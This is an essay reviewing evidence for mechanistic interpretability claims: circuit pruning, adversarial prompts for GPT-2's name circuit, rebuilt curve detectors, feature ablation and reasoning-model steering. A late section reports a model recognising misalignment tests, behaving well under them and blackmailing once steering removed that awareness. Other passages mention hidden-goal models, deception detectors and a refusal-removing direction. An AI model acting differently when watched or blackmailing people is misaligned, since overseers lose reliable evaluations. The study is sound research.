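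Drori presents this as a flaw in the pruning procedure, not in sparse training. One limitation of the post is that Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have been about 100 parts larger. One commenter was surprised, because zeroing had generally produced larger circuits in their own experiments, but called the evidence that parts change their roles "very crisp". Another suggested that pruning works by removing parts whose effects happen to cancel, and proposed letting an adversary choose which of the unwanted parts to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it survives the worst choice.

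Drori didn't test the bracket circuit, and the objection is weaker there because the evidence for that circuit isn't only its performance after pruning. Gao and colleagues also used it to predict mistakes in the full model, and those mistakes occurred. Drori's shortcut circuits failed this kind of test.

Even so, a circuit can predict behaviour well and misdescribe the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew in advance. A cross-layer transcoder re-expresses a model's computation as interpretable features linked across layers. In the toy model, it replaced a chain of several logical steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps. Someone using that explanation could predict the outputs correctly but be wrong about the effect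 of changing one of the intermediate steps.

### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues used their account of how GPT-2 small chooses a name to design an attack. In their account, the model discards the repeated name, "John", so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to make both names appear twice.

The model now ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the right name's average logit lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This shows that the harm came from repeating Mary's name and not merely from adding a sentence.

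The researchers acknowledge that the attack's examples are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. They also say they do not fully understand why the attack works. The heads that steer the model away from "John" began attending to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern that never arises in the sentences the researchers had used to work out the circuit.

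The account also overstated the size of the effect, though it correctly implied that repeating Mary's name would make the model less accurate. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have none left to choose from, and we might expect it to do no better than chance, but it was still right about three times in four.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked into this discrepancy. They wrote prompts in which the right name appeared twice, and others in which it appeared three times while the wrong name appeared twice. In the latter case they expected the algorithm to suppress the more frequent name and give the wrong answer. They then compared the written algorithm with both the isolated circuit and the full model. The figures are the average lead of the right name:

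| | Right name once | Right name twice | Right name three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written algorithm | Right | No clear answer | Wrong |
| Isolated circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |

The full model got worse with each repetition, but on average it still favoured the right name. Nainani and colleagues put its preference for that name at about 89% when the name appeared twice. This isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 23.4% error rate, because 89% matches the probability implied by the right name's average lead of 2.12 over the wrong one. A model can have that average lead and still make many individual errors.

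The isolated circuit did better than the full model because of the way researchers isolate it. Removing everything outside the circuit also removes the connections that carry information about a repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Only information about the repeated "John" can reach those heads, so the circuit always steers away from John. Nainani and colleagues call this effect, which does not occur in the full model, "S2 Hacking", after the label for the subject's second appearance.

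When they looked for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when the right name appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. These circuits recovered a little over three quarters of the model's lead. So Wang and colleagues had apparently found the right parts but had left out connections that the model did not need for the original sentences, and their summary of the algorithm did not cover how the model chooses between two repeated names. The order of the names seems to matter, because the model did better when the right name came first, and one head attended mostly to whichever name appeared first.

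### Mistakes the model already makes

Researchers can also test a circuit on ordinary prompts by checking whether it reproduces the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this for the name task and several others in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right answer would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. They therefore measured agreement separately for the model's correct answers and its errors.

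With the removed parts set to average values, Wang and colleagues' circuit and three found by automatic methods matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors (15.2% for Wang and colleagues' circuit). A model's errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse, and this could explain part of such a gap. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank or vanished on some multiple-choice science questions but remained on the name task.

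They then searched for attention heads that would restore the missing errors, and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 fresh prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14% of these errors and the extended one 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. As baselines, adding randomly chosen heads in a similar arrangement reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20%. So the extended circuit identified which prompts the model would get wrong, rather than just making more mistakes. But the researchers had selected the heads for reproducing errors, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those errors from the original account.

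The restored heads did show that the object being given affects which name the model chooses, which that account had left out. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit switched to the right name when the researchers replaced the information these heads took from the object, such as "bone", with information from "snack". The failures involving necklaces that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found had suggested such an effect.

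A simpler search can find large failures without using a circuit. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts and sorted the failures by object. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the others. They required the model's next word to be the right name, which is a stricter test than Wang and colleagues' check of which of the two names the model preferred. In some of the failures, the model may have begun to name a recipient other than those two people, which would not count against the circuit.

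Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi identified a real and easily found failure, but a mechanistic explanation for it did not hold up. The sparse autoencoder feature most strongly associated with failure was one for cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was confusing two senses of "keys". Removing the feature did not help, and accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The model's raw activations predicted failure just as well as the 100 best features. When the researchers generated new prompts with five random seeds, "the keys" caused failures every time, but this feature ranked first only once.

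### How surprising was the failure?

When a predicted failure occurs, it supports the step of the explanation that implies it. The long-list attack is evidence that the model averages its brackets, but it hardly tests how the model detects them. The failure caused by repeating Mary's name supports the claim that GPT-2 small detects repeated names, but not the claim that particular heads copy the remaining name to the output.

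A correctly predicted failure gives an interpretation less support if the failure was likely anyway. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which suggested that a written word might override what a picture showed. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The neurons gave a good reason to try this typographic attack, but anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have tried it too, and its success doesn't establish that those neurons were responsible.

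Searching for failures without using the circuit would help to measure this, by showing how often comparable changes to the prompt fool the model. If the interpretation gives a failure a probability of 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 16 when 5% of comparable changes fool the model, but only 2 when 40% do. The changes have to be comparable because any sensible attack would look impressive next to random edits that nobody would expect to matter. For the bracket model, a fair search would include longer lists and extra punctuation, which a programmer might try without knowing about the circuit.

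Researchers could also use the same search to test whether the circuit saves effort. They could give one group the circuit and another only the model, allow both equal time and an equal number of attempts, and count the distinct failures each group found. The first group's time would have to include the work of finding the circuit, which for the bracket model took a researcher about a day after the model had been trained and pruned. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues use random heads as a baseline, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use raw activations. These baselines are useful for testing how well a circuit or a set of features accounts for known failures, but they don't test whether it helps anyone discover new ones.

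## Evidence from rebuilding, editing and steering a model

An interpretation can correctly predict a failure and still be vague about every step the failure didn't involve. Rebuilding the mechanism leaves less room for vagueness, because it requires choosing a value for every weight. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code nobody wrote. On this analogy, an interpretation is an attempt to write the source code, and one way to check it is to compile it and compare the result with the original program.

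### Curve detectors written by hand

Olah and Cammarata rebuilt InceptionV1's curve neurons with hand-written weights, and this is the last of the seven arguments in *Zoom In*. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives the full account. Olah built the artificial network and Cammarata extended it for the article. Olah explained in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) that the weights came from a small Python program and cover hundreds of neurons in five layers.

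The network starts with filters that respond to edges at particular angles. Later layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into detectors for cleaner lines and simple curves, and finally into full curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights for simpler shapes that lie along its preferred curve. A detector for an arch, for example, would take input from rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right. The other curve detectors use the same pattern of weights, rotated, so a short explanation can cover around 50,000 parameters.

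The researchers then tested both sets of neurons on drawn curves, varying the radius and orientation. The artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did. They handled colour and texture less well, and Olah and colleagues had already noticed that the natural neurons respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours.

Rebuilding a circuit can expose a missing step that would go unnoticed in a diagram, because a network without that step probably won't detect curves. The match therefore shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to produce responses like these, without the many small weights in InceptionV1 that they don't understand.

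The rebuilt curve detector is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm. Any good curve detector fires for curves of the right radius and orientation, whatever algorithm it uses, and an engineer who had never studied InceptionV1 could write one. The rebuilt detector's intermediate neurons are better evidence because they have counterparts in the original network, connected in a similar way, but the researchers already knew that from reading the weights.

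A match on drawings also doesn't show that the artificial neurons could replace the natural ones. If the account captured everything that later layers use, transplanting the artificial neurons into InceptionV1 would hardly change its labels. This test is demanding because small differences can matter a great deal. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that slight differences in a layer that rescales activations significantly changed the behaviour of one software library's copy of the model. The paper's main finding was that sparse autoencoders reveal further curve detectors, which fill gaps in the known family. These aren't apparent from single neurons, so even a perfect copy of the curve neurons would have left them out.

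### The edit that *Zoom In* promised

*Zoom In* promised to try its weight-editing test on a circuit for dog heads, in which one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way.

The promised article never appeared. Distill, the online journal that published the series, lists nine articles in it, and none is devoted to dog heads. The closest substitute is a slide in the 2020 talk, where Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks causes the network to misclassify animals facing right.

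The direction matters because general damage should harm recognition of animals facing either way. But the slide gives no error rates and no result for animals facing left, and removing a detector is a cruder edit than rewriting one. The account of the circuit also supports a much stranger prediction, which would be unlikely to come true if the account were wrong. The neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it belongs. Mirroring their weights should produce a neuron that responds to a right-facing head on the left of its neck, an arrangement that almost no photograph contains.

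### Removing features by their labels

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested an edit more fully in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers wanted to remove its reliance on gender without using labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses.

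They began by looking for sparse autoencoder features that affected the classifier's answers. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's error when someone sets that feature to zero:

effect = error with the feature at zero − error in the normal run

Rerunning the model for every feature would have taken too long, so they estimated each feature's effect from gradients, which measure how quickly the error changes as an activation changes. This gave a circuit of 67 features. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set these to zero. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

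| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answer matches gender | Correct on profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
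| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match the gender label 50% of the time, so the edit almost eliminated the reliance on gender. General damage can't explain this, because accuracy on profession rose by more than 26 points. Choosing features by human judgement also worked as well overall as choosing them with the help of the gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group. The researchers had in effect predicted how the classifier would treat kinds of people who were absent from its training data. But they knew that gender was the problem, and someone who didn't might have judged the features differently. Removing 55 of the 67 features at random would also have been a useful comparison.

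The edit is stronger evidence for the feature labels than for the circuit as a whole, because it does not use the connections between features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on three language models, using a circuit-finding method that needs less computation, and achieves similar accuracy with fewer features. Different circuits can therefore lead to similarly accurate edits.

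In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda called the biographies result particularly exciting, as a possible start of real-world uses for sparse autoencoders. Nanda added that if autoencoders were as useful as researchers thought, they should beat existing methods in a fair comparison on at least some real-world tasks.

Nanda's own team then found evidence against one version of this hope. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority as a result. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset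 when researchers already know what they want to study.

This failure is compatible with the biographies result, where Marks and colleagues had a person read the features and discard the misleading ones. The failed prediction was that using a few interpretable features would be enough to make a classifier more robust. The failure is evidence against that general claim, but it doesn't settle whether any particular feature has the right label.

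### Knowing how and knowing when

Researchers can also try to rebuild the difference between two models. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training that leads it to work through problems in long written steps, and its base model is the model before that training. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared the predictions of such a pair token by token. The predictions mostly agreed but diverged sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was also decent at going back over its work. They hypothesised that the base model can already do such things and that the extra training teaches it when to do them.

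To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid. The base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, a sparse autoencoder sorts the reasoning model's activations into one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. The hybrid then adds the steering vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. The measure of success is how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closes:

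gap recovered = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

On a set of school maths problems, one base model with 32 billion parameters scored 69.5%, its reasoning version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid closed about 94% of the gap between the base and reasoning models.

Across three sets of maths problems, the average was about 76% for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. These hybrids steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. The method mostly failed for four other reasoning models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues give the average for these four as 11%, though the results they list for the three sets average about 8%. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds only for some reasoning models.

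The researchers also tested altered versions of the hybrid, using two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The intact hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Steering towards a randomly chosen kind of step cut this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random moments recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base model. Both the kind of step and its timing mattered, as the hypothesis implies.

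The hybrid uses the reasoning model throughout, so the reasoning model could be supplying the answers. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied occasionally, can't carry that much information. The reasoning model does show where the base model is about to depart from a better solution, and steering in any direction might help there. But this explains only part of the effect, because the hybrid with randomly chosen kinds of step had the same information about where to steer and recovered at most 28%. A more serious limitation is that the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token. The vectors therefore show what steering can get the base model to do, which may differ from what reinforcement learning changed.

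The failures are harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may have taught those models new ways of reasoning, or that the training procedure may not have found the right vectors.

### Control without much understanding

Anthropic's researchers had a much less complete explanation to work from when they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend) had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a test-awareness vector made from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind cites this as proof that partial understanding can be enough, and describes the researchers' understanding of what was happening in the model as "highly incomplete".

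The obvious explanation is that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. But the vector might also have weakened the model's caution, which would cause misbehaviour even in a model that had not recognised the tests. Comparing the vector with random ones of the same size can rule out general damage but not weakened caution, because a random vector is unlikely to affect caution specifically. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that such behaviour depends on awareness of the test and isn't a side effect of the steering.

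The obvious explanation is less secure because, in the same post, several other vectors completely stopped the model from saying that it might be in a test, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The model may still have recognised the tests without saying so, or the vector that did lead to blackmail may have had some additional effect. The rise to 8% is compatible with either. A better test would use scenarios that the model doesn't recognise as tests even without steering. If the vector works by removing that recognition, it should make little difference there, whereas a vector that weakens caution should still increase misbehaviour.

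Steering with an interpretable feature also provides only limited evidence. Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with an amplified autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. In his annotated list, Nanda treats this as a sign that the feature has a real effect in the model, but not that autoencoders are the best way to steer.

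A successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores something. To locate a fact in a language model, researchers can corrupt the words that name its subject, then restore the original activations one layer at a time and see which layer brings back the right answer. Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that this method gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit to change the fact. Many earlier researchers had checked a supposed location by editing the model there and seeing the expected change. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the location is necessary or the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger.

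Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score for an answer, the next adds 4, and the model gives that answer only if the total reaches 10. Adding another 3 at either layer will produce the answer, so the edit's success doesn't reveal how much each layer was contributing, or whether it was contributing anything.

An edit is better evidence for an interpretation if the interpretation determines the edit's details in advance and also implies what should stay the same. Marks and colleagues used the features' labels, not the balanced test, to choose which features to remove. If they had tried fifty sets of features on that test and kept the best, its success would have been weak evidence that the labels were right. Much useful engineering does work by trial and error. Google DeepMind describes a project to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in all of its training data. The researchers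 went through several failed methods and candidate datasets before they settled on removing unwanted concepts from the model's activations. To support an explanation of why such a method works, researchers would need to derive a further prediction from the explanation and test it on behaviour they had not used in the search.

### Whether tasks crowd out understanding

Critics of Google DeepMind's approach argued in 2026 that judging interpretability by its success on tasks will gradually displace understanding as a goal. A method can improve a safety metric without helping anyone understand how the model works, and a real discovery may not improve any metric. If projects continue only when they beat simpler methods that don't examine a model's internals, researchers will have the extra work of studying those internals without the freedom to pursue what they find. One example is a technique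 in which a language model describes another model's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which statement, and the descriptions can include information that isn't in the activation.

Researchers may also overfit to their measure. Google DeepMind concedes this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and miss real strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their measure could diverge from their goal, and to test on different data. A more sympathetic critic calls this good advice but objects that it gives researchers no way to know when their measure has stopped tracking the goal.

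The DeepMind post had already answered part of this criticism by arguing that proxy tasks can test understanding. In one study it mentions, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. Another example is the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, which implies that removing the direction will make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The post also says that beating other methods matters less when a project's contribution is understanding, as long as the researchers test a non-trivial prediction.

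This is a good reply for tasks that nobody could pass without the relevant understanding. The refusal example comes close, because it involves predicting what removing a specific part of the model will do. The hidden-goal task is less specific, since someone might discover the goal by questioning the model without knowing how the network represents it. The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports its case that tasks are informative, but it learned mostly about how useful autoencoders are from the tasks, and much less about how any particular model works.
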